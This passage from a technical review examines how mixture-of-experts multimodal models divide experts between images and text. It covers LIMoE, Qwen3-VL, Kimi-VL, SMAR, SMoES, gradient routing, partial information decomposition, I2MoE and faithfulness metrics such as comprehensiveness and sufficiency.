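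where $p(\cdot \mid x_i)$ is the router's distribution over experts for token $i$ and $\bar{p}_m$ is the average of these distributions. The local loss makes the router decisive about each token. Used alone on text, it made matters worse, since the easiest way to be decisive was to choose the same expert every time. The global loss prevents this by requiring the modality as a whole to use a range of experts. An even spread over $S$ experts has entropy $\log S$, so setting $\tau = \log 9$ asks for at least nine.

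With both losses, training became stable. A medium-sized model classified 57.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on that task, compared with 17.5% under the ordinary losses. The losses also helped when images and captions had equal numbers of tokens, so the token imbalance can't have been the only problem.

Some of the resulting experts processed one modality and others processed both. No loss in the final model rewarded routing the two modalities to different experts, and Mustafa and colleagues observed that modality experts also formed under the ordinary losses, although the routing kept changing. But a training setting, $\tau$, largely determined how many experts processed text. When they varied $\tau$ for text, about $e^{\tau}$ experts processed it, while nearly all experts processed images. Accuracy hardly depended on $\tau$ once it was high enough. Setting it for at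 least 9 text experts gave 56.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and setting it for at least 25 gave 57.2%. The number of text experts in such a model is therefore weak evidence of how many are needed to process language.

Mustafa and colleagues also tried fixed, separate pools of experts for images and text. These performed about as well as the shared pool and trained stably without the extra losses, but the researchers preferred a shared pool because it extends more easily to many modalities and tasks.

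### Training Qwen3-VL on text alone

If balancing shapes which modality uses an expert, changing the mix of training data should change how experts are divided between modalities. Ge and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL on text only, to see whether text would take over the vision-exclusive experts once the images stopped. They based the experiment on the visual cortex of blind people, which other senses can take over.

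Training ran for 1,200 steps on about 19 million tokens of chat dialogue. It updated the router directly and every expert through small LoRA matrices. Seven conditions differed only in how they treated the routing. Before training, the router made 2.7% of its selections for text from the 727 vision-exclusive experts, which make up 11.8% of the pool. The table gives that share after training, along with perplexity on unseen dialogues, which is converted from the losses that Ge and colleagues report.

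| Balancing during text-only training | Text selections going to vision-exclusive experts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.1% | 2.40 |
| auxiliary loss, coefficient 0.01 | 3.6% | 2.40 |
| auxiliary loss, coefficient 0.1 | 4.5% | 2.40 |
| coefficient 0.01, vision-exclusive experts frozen | 3.6% | 2.40 |
| coefficient 0.01, vision-exclusive experts blocked | 2.9% | 2.40 |
| bias, update rate 0.001 | 11.3% | 2.55 |
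| bias, update rate 0.02 | 9.9% | 2.54 |

Even a strong auxiliary loss moved little text onto these experts. Freezing the experts made no difference, so the small shift came from the router choosing them more often, not from the experts adapting to text. The bias moved far more text, but it is designed to do nearly that, since it keeps changing until every expert has its share. Text gained nothing from the extra experts, and its perplexity was about 6% higher while the bias was active.

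The bias also changed how images were routed, although the training data contained none. With the bias active, 59% of image-token selections went to the vision-exclusive experts, up from 27%. Training had raised the bias of these experts because text tokens rarely selected them, and the router adds the same bias for every token. Image tokens already tended to select these experts, so the added bias shifted many more of their selections. The experts' share of image selections was now about five times their share of text selections, down from ten times.

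The model retained its vision ability after all seven treatments. Ge and colleagues then trained each version on image captions for 400 steps and compared it with a copy that had skipped the text-only phase. On four image tests, every version scored within two questions of that copy, with one exception. The version with the faster-changing bias scored three questions lower on TextVQA, and its bias had stayed on during the caption training. Each test had only 40 questions, so a difference of two questions is five percentage points. The training was brief and LoRA limits how far an expert can change, so a longer period without images might still damage vision.

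### Removing Kimi-VL's bias

In a second experiment, which needed no training, Ge and colleagues set the bias of every expert in the released Kimi-VL to zero and ran the same images and questions. The number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, of which 40 had also been exclusive with the bias. Image tokens were concentrated on fewer experts, and the eight most used in each layer received 54% of image selections, up from 27%. No test score moved by more than five points, which is within the sampling error for 120 questions. Removing the vision-exclusive experts did little harm to performance with or without the bias.

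Ge and colleagues conclude that load balancing creates the exclusive experts rather than revealing them. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the bias adds the same constant to an expert's score for image and text tokens and so can't by itself cause them to be routed differently. It could make an expert exclusive only because the router already scored that expert higher for images than for text. In Kimi-VL, the bias seems to have amplified a preference that the router had learned.

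Some of the fall may also come from the requirement that a vision-exclusive expert get more than its even share of image selections, which is about 1.6% in Kimi-VL. With the bias, the 56 experts outside a layer's top eight averaged 1.3% each, so many would exceed that threshold. Without it, they averaged 0.8%. An expert could therefore stop counting as vision-exclusive because it received fewer images, even if it received no more text. Counting experts by balanced text share alone, with and without the bias, would show how much of the change is due to this requirement.

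Comparing models doesn't settle the matter either. Ge and colleagues report that models with more balanced routing have more exclusive experts. They measure balance by the effective number of experts, which gives less weight to experts rarely used for images. This number is 96 in Qwen3-VL and 55 in Kimi-VL, or 75% of Qwen3-VL's 128 experts per layer and 86% of Kimi-VL's 64. Kimi-VL therefore spreads images over a larger share of its experts, yet it has a smaller share of exclusive experts.

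Both experiments started from trained models whose routers had developed under balancing, so removing it at the end does not show what would have formed without it from the start. A better test would be to train several copies of one model from scratch with different strengths of balancing. LIMoE comes closest to this. Its number of text experts can be adjusted, which supports Ge and colleagues' broader point that such counts reflect training pressure as well as the needs of the task.

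### Enforcing a distance between modalities

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to separate the modalities. In *SMAR*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2025) wanted to add vision to a language model without losing its skill with text. They reasoned that if images and text used different experts, training on images would overwrite less of what the text experts had learned.

For each modality $m$ and expert $e$, SMAR multiplies how often the router selects the expert, $F_{m,e}$, by the average weight it gives the expert, $R_{m,e}$. Dividing by the total over all experts yields a distribution $q_m$. The distance between the image and text distributions is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the loss penalises distances outside a chosen band:

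$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_v \,\|\, q_t) + \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_v)\big]$$

$$L_{\mathrm{SMAR}} = \max(0,\; d_{\min} - d) + \max(0,\; d - d_{\max})$$

Xia and colleagues preferred the version with a band from 1.5 to 2.0, which requires less separation than it may seem to. Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them, with 75% of image tokens going to expert 1 and 75% of text tokens to expert 2. Frequency and average weight are then equal, so their product squares each share, and a split of 75% to 25% becomes 90% to 10% after normalization. The distance is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, so the layer satisfies the loss even though a quarter of each modality's tokens still go to the other modality's expert.

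Xia and colleagues applied SMAR to Mixtral 8×7B, a language model with eight experts per layer, using training data that was only 2.5% pure text. Some experts developed stronger modality preferences, and one in layer 13 processed almost only text. Averaged over six text benchmarks, the model kept 86.6% of the original model's score with SMAR, compared with 82.8% with only a load-balancing loss and 81.6% with neither.

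Nearly all of that advantage comes from MBPP, a set of programming problems on which the original model scored 49.0, the SMAR version 28.4 and the load-balanced version 14.8. Across the other five benchmarks, retention was 90.7% with SMAR, 90.3% with load balancing and 90.2% with neither. Xia and colleagues suspect that the programming scores depend on following the required code format, so SMAR may have preserved the model's ability to follow instructions more than its knowledge of language.

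Adding a load-balancing loss to SMAR reduced the smallest distance between modalities in any layer and lowered the programming score, and the final model omits it. In this setting, balancing worked against dividing the experts by modality. With only eight experts, a group reserved for the rarer modality would receive far fewer tokens than balancing requires.

### Rewarding separation without fixing it

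Bo and colleagues developed a method, SMoES, that keeps load balancing but stops it from opposing the division. They sort each layer's experts by how much text they receive, split them into eight groups and balance the load only within each group. A second loss rewards the groups for differing in modality. If $P(m,k)$ is the joint probability of modality $m$ and group $k$, calculated from the router's scores, training maximises the mutual information

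$$I(M;B) = \sum_{m}\sum_{k} P(m,k)\,\log\frac{P(m,k)}{P(m)\,P(k)}$$

This reward is zero when the group and the modality are independent. With two modalities in equal amounts, it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ when the group fully determines the modality. Mustafa and colleagues had earlier tried a similar reward in LIMoE, calculated for single experts, and found that it slightly reduced accuracy.

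SMoES also changes what counts as an image token. Each token starts with a vision score of 1 for image or 0 for text, and the score changes as attention moves information between positions. For example, if a text token places 70% of its attention on image positions scored 1, and the update from attention has the same magnitude as the token's own vector, its vision score rises from 0 to 0.35. The loss then treats the token as partly visual, which fits the finding that text positions carry much of the visual information. A variant estimates the score from how closely the token's vector resembles typical image and text vectors in that layer.

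Bo and colleagues measure separation with a specialisation index, the average of $2\,|b(e) - 0.5|$ over all experts, where $b(e)$ is the balanced text share. An index of 0 means both modalities use every expert equally, and 1 means complete separation. In the two-expert example above, the index is 0.5.

*Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs* built vision-language models from four language models and trained each with ordinary routing, with SMAR and with SMoES. The supplement has results for all four. The table shows the best SMAR setting and the attention-based version of SMoES, with accuracy changes relative to ordinary routing.

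| Language model | Index, ordinary | Index, SMAR | Index, SMoES | Image tasks, SMAR | Image tasks, SMoES | Text tasks, SMAR | Text tasks, SMoES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 0.177 | 0.543 | 0.487 | +0.6% | +1.8% | −11.3% | +6.2% |
| OLMoE | 0.205 | 0.485 | 0.620 | −0.4% | +0.5% | −0.1% | +6.7% |
| Moonlight | 0.380 | 0.673 | 0.442 | −2.8% | +0.2% | −30.3% | +4.5% |
| Qwen3-MoE | 0.284 | 0.553 | 0.726 | +0.7% | +1.3% | −5.4% | +0.1% |

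SMAR's weaker results on text seem to contradict Xia and colleagues, who designed it to protect language ability. But Xia and colleagues compared their model with the original language model, while Bo and colleagues compared theirs with a vision-language model that used ordinary routing. Bo and colleagues add that SMAR was designed for models with at most eight experts, whereas the models they tested have 64 or 128 small ones.

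Separating the experts more did not reliably improve performance. When SMoES used fixed labels of 1 for images and 0 for text, DeepSeekMoE's index rose to 0.904 but its overall score fell by 0.3%. Assigning the experts to modalities outright raised the index to 1 but lowered the score by at least 6.6%. Much of the 6.2% gain on text in the table comes from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, where the score rose from 49.1 to 56.4. The score on MMLU's exam questions rose from 46.2 to 46.5.

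Nevertheless, near-complete separation need not reduce performance. With a stronger reward for separation, OLMoE reached an index of 0.982 and scored 0.7% higher overall than with ordinary routing. The same setting gave DeepSeekMoE an index of only 0.610, and according to the supplement, strong rewards can make training unstable.

These experiments also test how balancing affects the division, with mixed results. On DeepSeekMoE, raising the weight of the balancing loss from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the index from 0.578 to 0.290, the opposite of what one would expect if balancing created modality experts. But accuracy also fell by 45%, so the index may have dropped because the model was broken. On OLMoE, the index showed no clear trend. Among the models with ordinary routing, Moonlight has the highest index and is the only one whose router adds a bias, which fits Ge and colleagues' account of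 Kimi-VL. The supplement instead attributes Moonlight's high index to its architecture and earlier training, and one model isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Neither Xia and colleagues nor Bo and colleagues set out to make models interpretable. Bo and colleagues stress accuracy and speed. Placing experts that serve the same modality on the same chip cut communication between chips by 56.1% and raised throughput by 12.3%. The specialisation index only summarises the routing record. A lesion study comparing an SMoES model with its ordinary counterpart would show whether removing enforced image experts harms performance more than removing the ones Ge and colleagues found dispensable.

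### Confining what a module learns

Gradient routing controls which parameters learn from which data, whereas SMAR and SMoES control which experts tokens go to. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) wanted to place a capability in a known part of a network so that an engineer could later delete it.

A network learns by passing gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, backwards from the error. Gradient routing blocks some of them with a mask $m$ chosen for each piece of data. If $a$ is a layer's output, the layer passes on

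$$x = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $\mathrm{sg}$ passes a value forwards unchanged but lets no gradient back. The two terms add up to $a$ whatever the mask, so the network computes the same output as before. The mask only decides which parts of it learn from this example.

Cloud and colleagues first trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They let images of 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a new decoder on the last 16 alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. This is stronger evidence of separation than a routing record, because it shows that most of the information about 0 to 4 was absent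 from that half. Splitting the data would not have been enough to produce this separation, since an ordinary network trained on only five of the digits also learned an encoding from which a decoder could reconstruct the other five.

For language models, they combined the masks with deletion. They added extra neurons to a model with 28 million parameters and trained it on children's stories. In stories that mentioned forests or trees, selected tokens trained mainly the extra neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair incidental damage. They wanted a model that predicts forest stories badly and can't easily relearn them. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed the ability to predict them better than every alternative they tried, including training a new model without the labelled stories. They report that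 the method also worked in a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

Gradient routing can outperform filtering because related knowledge collects in the same place, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they confined learning about the token "California" to a single number in the vectors that pass between layers. Tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, although no mask applied to them. They also trained an agent to move to two kinds of square in a simple grid world. Deleting the module for one kind steered the agent towards the other, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

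Unlike removing the vision-exclusive experts, these deletions had specific effects, probably because training had confined the abilities to the parts that Cloud and colleagues later removed. They did not test models that combine images with text, and masking by token type alone would not extend the method to such models, because text experts would still learn from pictures through the visual information that attention brings to text positions. To keep visual knowledge out of the text experts, a developer would have to block their learning on every example that contains an image, and some other module would have to learn to answer the questions.

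## Experts trained for kinds of interaction between modalities

A developer can also train experts for kinds of interaction between modalities instead of for individual modalities. Information theory defines these interactions (unique, redundant and synergistic) more exactly than the "Great work" example did.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that several sources provide about a target into parts, a method known as partial information decomposition. For two modalities $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a label $Y$, there are four parts: redundancy $R$, the unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ of each modality, and synergy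 $S$. They satisfy

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$$I(X_1; Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2; Y) = R + U_2$$

In the simplest examples, the label is a fair coin toss, so there is one bit to account for:

- **Unique:** $X_1$ is a copy of the label and $X_2$ never changes. The whole bit is unique to $X_1$.
- **Redundant:** Both modalities are copies of the label, so either one is enough.
- **Synergistic:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are separate coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Someone who knows only that $X_1$ is 1 still has to guess, because the label depends on $X_2$. Each modality alone provides zero bits, and together they provide one.

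Most data are less clear-cut. Suppose the label is 1 only when both tosses are 1 (AND). Each toss alone provides 0.31 bits about the label, and the pair provides 0.81. The equations above allow $R = 0.31$, no unique information and $S = 0.5$, but also $R = 0$, unique information of 0.31 for each toss and $S = 0.19$. We need another rule to choose between these answers because there are only three equations for four unknowns.

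*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the decomposition to multimodal learning, using a rule from Bertschinger and colleagues. The rule compares the data with every distribution in which each modality alone has the same relation to the label, but the modalities may occur together in different combinations. Synergy is the actual total information minus the smallest total among these distributions. For AND, this gives the first answer, with 0.5 bits of synergy.

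Researchers disagree about which rule is right. For each possible value of the label, Williams and Beer's own rule takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, then averages these minimums to get the redundancy. The two rules give different results when the label is a pair of independent coin tosses and each modality shows one of them. Bertschinger's rule gives each modality one unique bit, which matches intuition. But each modality provides one bit about every possible pair, so Williams and Beer's rule gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture the idea of redundancy, and proposes another.

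The dispute may have no neat solution. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) report that researchers still disagree on which properties a definition must have. They also prove that no definition can satisfy three natural properties at once: no part is ever negative, relabelling the data changes nothing, and the redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other given the first.

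The number of parts also grows quickly, to 18 for three modalities and 166 for four, because information can, for example, be available either from one modality or from two others combined. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this growth among the field's open challenges. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) showed that the two-source rule can't be extended to such a decomposition without some parts becoming negative.

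### Sorting the training data

*MMOE* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) sorts training examples into three groups without calculating these quantities, and trains one expert on each group. A language model predicts each example's label from the text alone, and a vision-language model predicts it from the image alone. An example counts as redundant if both predictions are right, unique if exactly one is right, and synergistic if neither is.

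They developed it because existing models do much worse on some of these groups than on others. They tested ALBEF, a vision-language model, on MMSD2.0, a set of sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts with pictures. ALBEF's F1 score was 88.7 on the redundant examples, 76.0 on the unique ones and 24.4 on the synergistic ones. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were sarcastic with the share of sarcastic posts that were flagged. In a typical synergistic case, the text welcomes a happy spring and the picture shows a cold winter scene.

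The sorting rule partly explains the size of the gap. On a yes-or-no task, an example counts as synergistic whenever both single-modality models are wrong, so this group will also include mislabelled posts and posts that are simply hard. The image-only model was right 49.6% of the time on MMSD2.0, about as often as guessing. Yet when the text-only model gets a post right, the image-only model's prediction determines whether the post counts as redundant or unique.

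The three MMoE experts receive both image and text. Another model estimates which kind of interaction a new example involves, and its estimates weight the sum of the experts' outputs. Training on synergistic examples raised the F1 score on that group from 24.4 to 29.0 for ALBEF and from 20.6 to 49.0 for BLIP2, another vision-language model. But an expert could improve on this group just by learning to reverse the answer that the text suggests, because that answer is always wrong in these examples.

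The gains for whole systems were smaller. ALBEF's accuracy on MMSD2.0 rose from 81.8% to 82.3%. Yu and colleagues consider the weighting the main bottleneck, because sending each test example to the expert for its group gave much better results. However, sorting the test examples requires their correct labels, which no deployed system has.

To check whether any three experts would do as well, they also compared their experts on URFunny, a humour detection test, with three trained on random groups of the same sizes. They scored each example by whichever expert had the lowest loss. The average loss was 0.585 for the sorted groups and 0.694 for the random ones. This favours sorting, but the measure also favours experts that disagree, even if their disagreement reflects no skill at the task. On a yes-or-no task, one expert that always gives a confident "yes" and another that always gives a confident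 "no" would together score almost perfectly.

### Training roles by hiding a modality

*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) trains its experts together on all the data, without sorting it first. For $n$ modalities, the model has $n + 2$ experts: a uniqueness expert for each modality, one synergy expert and one redundancy expert. Each is a complete fusion network that takes in every modality and makes its own prediction. All of them run for every input, unlike the experts in a language model's MoE layers.

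The model makes a prediction as follows:

1. An encoder for each modality turns the input into a vector or a set of vectors.
2. Every expert receives the encoded inputs from all modalities and produces a prediction $\hat{y}_i$, with one score per class in a classification task.
3. A small weighting network receives the same encoded inputs and gives each expert a weight $w_i$.
4. The output is the weighted sum of the experts' predictions,

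$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n+2} w_i\, \hat{y}_i$$

During training, each expert also runs $n$ more times, each time with one modality's encoding replaced by random numbers. Let $y^{(0)}$ be an expert's prediction from the full input and $y^{(j)}$ its prediction with modality $j$ replaced. In classification tasks, the expert for modality $i$, the synergy expert and the redundancy expert have these losses:

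$$L_{\mathrm{uni},i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max\big(0,\; \|y^{(0)} - y^{(j)}\| - \|y^{(0)} - y^{(i)}\| + m\big)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{syn}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \cos\big(y^{(0)}, y^{(j)}\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{red}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \Big(1 - \cos\big(y^{(0)}, y^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

The uniqueness loss trains an expert to change its prediction more when its own modality is missing than when another is, by at least a margin $m$. The synergy loss trains an expert to change its prediction when any modality is missing, and the redundancy loss trains an expert to keep its prediction the same.

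For example, suppose an expert gives "approves" and "disapproves" the scores (2, 0) when it receives both words and a gesture, (2, 0) without the gesture, and (0, 2) without the words. With a margin of 1, the uniqueness loss for words is max(0, 0 − 2.83 + 1) = 0. The same predictions would have a synergy loss of 0.5 and a redundancy loss of 0.5. The lowest possible loss is −1 for synergy and 0 for redundancy.

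The training objective is the task loss on the weighted sum plus a coefficient $\lambda$ times the average of these interaction losses.

### Accuracy on five datasets

Xin and colleagues tested I2MoE on five datasets:

- ADNI has 2,380 samples for classifying Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, genes, clinical records and biological specimens.
- MIMIC-IV has 9,003 hospital patients, and the task is to predict death within a year.
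- IMDB has 25,959 films to sort by genre from their posters and plots.
- MOSI has 2,199 video clips labelled for sentiment.
- ENRICO has 1,460 app screens to sort by design.

The table compares MulT, a multimodal transformer, with an I2MoE model built from MulT networks and with the best of six other fusion methods. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and random guessing scores 50.

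| Dataset and measure | MulT | I2MoE with MulT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, accuracy | 59.6 | 65.1 | 62.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, accuracy | 72.4 | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, AUROC | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| IMDB, micro F1 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 58.2 |
| MOSI, accuracy | 68.8 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| ENRICO, accuracy | 47.4 | 48.2 | 47.8 |

I2MoE improves on plain MulT on four of the datasets, but by a wide margin only on ADNI. SwitchGate, a sparse mixture of experts, is more accurate than I2MoE on MIMIC-IV (71.0) and MOSI (72.4), although Xin and colleagues write that I2MoE beats advanced baselines, including SwitchGate, on every dataset. When they built I2MoE from three other fusion methods, accuracy on MIMIC-IV fell each time, by as much as 11.8 points, while AUROC rose. They attribute this to imbalanced data, where a model can be accurate by favouring the more common outcome.

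I2MoE has four to six times as many parameters as MulT, so its gains might come from size alone. To test this, Xin and colleagues trained the same experts without the interaction loss. Accuracy was 6.35 points lower on ADNI, 2.42 lower on MOSI and 0.59 lower on ENRICO, which brought all three close to plain MulT. The extra experts alone therefore added little, and something about the interaction loss improved the results on ADNI. The ENRICO difference is about one app screen in a test set of 219.

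It is less clear whether the roles caused the improvement on ADNI. Filling in a missing modality with zeros instead of random numbers keeps every role but lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, nearly as much as dropping the interaction loss. Using the average encoding lowered it by 5.2 points. Xin and colleagues argue that such replacements may leave traces of the missing modality, but a vector of zeros contains no information about the patient. The random numbers may have helped in another way, for instance by making the model less sensitive to noise. Every other change they tried also lowered accuracy on ADNI by more than 5 points, so the full model may have been unusually well tuned for that dataset.

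*Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), an independent study, gives a different picture of which experts matter. It applied I2MoE to health records divided into groups such as diagnoses and procedures. Removing the synergy expert, the redundancy expert or both did not significantly lower performance, although the weighting network had given these experts substantial weight. As with the vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL, heavy use did not mean that an expert was necessary.

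### How often the experts disagree

If the experts learned different roles, they should often make different predictions. Xin and colleagues counted the test cases in which the experts did not all give the same answer. The accuracy figures below are derived from their counts.

| Dataset | Cases with disagreement | Accuracy when experts disagree | Accuracy when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 81% | 60% | 87% |
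| MIMIC-IV | 85% | 75% | 42% |
| IMDB | 99.99% | 16% | 0% |
| MOSI | 60% | 63% | 85% |
| ENRICO | 98% | 48% | 80% |

The disagreement rates are high, but they depend partly on the task. An IMDB prediction covers 23 genres, so experts that differ on a single genre count as disagreeing, and they agreed on only about one case in ten thousand. The rates also don't show what the experts disagree about. Networks trained from different random starting points give different answers on hard cases too, so comparing these rates with those of the version without the interaction loss would show how much of the disagreement comes from the experts' roles.

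The accuracy of single experts also raises doubts about a strict division of labour. On MOSI, the whole model was only 0.6 points more accurate than an individual expert. Either one kind of interaction is nearly enough for that task, or the expert uses evidence it was not meant to use.

### What the weights are meant to explain

Xin and colleagues write in a lay summary of the method that the scores show which expert matters most for each patient's diagnosis. They interpret the weights for single samples and for whole datasets.

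Xin and colleagues' example of a single sample is a film whose correct genres include animation and whose poster shows cartoon characters. The poster's uniqueness expert and the redundancy expert gave positive scores for animation, while the synergy expert gave a negative one. The weighting network gave the first two more weight, and the total was positive. Xin and colleagues take this to mean that the cartoon characters made a unique contribution. However, the plot might also suggest an animated film, and the positive redundancy score is consistent with that. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) describes measuring interactions in single samples as an open issue, so there is no accepted value to compare their interpretation with.

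Xin and colleagues look at how the weights are distributed over all test samples in each dataset. On ENRICO, the screenshot's expert dominates. On ADNI and MOSI, the weights are fairly even, which they describe as balanced or equal contributions. On MIMIC-IV, the weights vary widely from patient to patient.

Other researchers have adopted the design but differ in how cautiously they interpret its weights. *IMEX-FND* (2026), a fake-news detector with similar losses, treats the weights as an attribution, a measure of how much each kind of interaction contributed. The health-record study interprets them only as "model allocation patterns", because all its groups came from the same record and dividing the record differently changed the weights.

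### Whether the losses enforce the roles

In Mixture-of-Transformers, the code prevents image parameters from processing text tokens, but in I2MoE every expert receives every modality, so only the interaction loss keeps the expert assigned to the poster from using the plot. Xin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 on ADNI but to 0.01 on MIMIC-IV, so the loss enforced the experts' roles fifty times less strongly on the dataset where the weights varied most.

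An expert can satisfy its loss perfectly without having the role its name suggests. The colleague who says "Great work" with a thumbs-up gives redundant evidence of approval. An expert that uses only the words predicts approval, and its prediction changes if random numbers replace the words but not if they replace the gesture. That satisfies the uniqueness loss for words, although the evidence isn't unique to them. In the notation above, the expert can use all of $R + U_1$, not just $U_1$. This may be why removing the redundancy expert did so little harm in the health-record study.

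The other two losses are also easy to satisfy in unintended ways. An expert that gives every input the same scores has a redundancy loss of zero. An expert that reacts erratically to random numbers can have a low synergy loss, even if its reactions are unrelated to the label. The task loss discourages useless predictions, but it applies only to the weighted sum, so other experts can compensate for a useless one.

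With more than two modalities, I2MoE has no suitable expert for some evidence. Suppose a diagnosis depends on a scan and a gene together. Removing the clinical records doesn't change the diagnosis, so this evidence doesn't fit the synergy expert, whose prediction is supposed to change when any modality is missing. It doesn't fit the redundancy expert or a single uniqueness expert either. For the four modalities in ADNI, I2MoE has six experts, while a full decomposition would have 166 parts.

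Xin and colleagues connect their losses to partial information decomposition in an appendix, but the losses in that argument compare each expert's predictions with the correct label. The interaction losses they use in training compare an expert's predictions only with one another, so they measure how much a prediction changes rather than how much information it contains about the label.

### Several explanations for one output

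Even if every expert captured only its intended kind of interaction, its weight alone wouldn't show how much it contributed. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the output, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a score of 2 adds 0.4. The sample-level reading shows these products as well as the weights, but the dataset-level reading uses only the weights, so it can rank an expert first even if its scores are usually close to zero.

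The products are also inconclusive, because different experts can produce the same sum. The table shows three hypothetical models that give a film the same score for animation. Each cell is an expert's score multiplied by its weight.

| Model | Poster only | Plot only | Synergy | Redundancy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 2.0 | 0.1 × 0 | 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.1 × 0 | 0.3 × 3.0 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 1.2 |
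| C | 0.4 × 2.0 | 0.1 × 0 | 0.1 × 3.0 | 0.4 × 0.25 | 1.2 |

In model A, the poster alone contributes 0.8 of the 1.2. In model B, it contributes 0.2, and the synergy expert contributes 0.9. The models have the same weights and output, so a reader who saw only those couldn't tell them apart. This can happen for every film at once. Each expert receives both the poster and the plot, so one expert can add any function of them to its score and another can subtract the same function, adjusted for the weights. The task loss stays the same, so only the interaction loss can favour one model over the other.

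Even the interaction loss may not distinguish model C from model A. Each expert contributes exactly as much in both models, but the redundancy expert has four times the weight of the synergy expert in model C and less weight than the synergy expert in model A. The synergy and redundancy losses use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, so neither loss changes if the synergy expert triples all its scores and the redundancy expert halves its own. Models A and C could therefore have the same total loss in a classification task, even though their weights suggest opposite conclusions about whether synergy or redundancy matters more.

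In a trained model, the experts' scores are real intermediate results, and the weighted sum correctly describes how the model combined them. But calling one of those scores "synergy" is a further claim, which needs tests on data with known interactions. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) describes a later version of I2MoE that keeps separate vectors for image patches and words. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) uses that version to test explanations one feature at a time.

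A simpler check would compare the models that Xin and colleagues have already trained, using three random seeds for each experiment. If a film's explanation changes from "unique" to "synergistic" between seeds while its predicted genres stay the same, the explanation depends on the training run as well as the film.

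## Testing whether expert-based explanations match the model's behaviour

Two I2MoE models can assign a film the same genre with different explanations, so a correct genre doesn't show that the explanation is right. A more direct test is to remove the parts of the input that are important according to the explanation and measure how much the model's output changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

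DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two scores for this test. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts from the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the features that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without those features. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the evidence ought to lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, because the evidence alone ought to preserve the score.

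Suppose a model gives a film a score of 0.90 for "music", and the explanation consists of a fifth of the input features, including the piano on the poster and the word "piano" in the plot. If the score falls to 0.50 without these features, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If the score is 0.80 with only these features, sufficiency is 0.10.

These numbers mean little without a control, because removing any fifth of the input might lower the score. The usual control is to remove the same number of features at random. If the score is 0.85 without a random fifth and 0.35 with only a random fifth, random comprehensiveness is 0.05 and random sufficiency is 0.55. The explanation therefore beats chance by 0.35 on comprehensiveness and 0.45 on sufficiency. These differences are called gaps, and a larger gap is better for both measures.

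The result also depends on how many features one removes. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the changes, a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random words, 0.129 for the words with the highest attention weights and 0.187 for words chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered inputs. The attention-based choices agreed better than LIME's with the passages that people had marked as evidence, so an explanation can look more sensible to readers but be less faithful to the model.

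### Experts that process words and image patches

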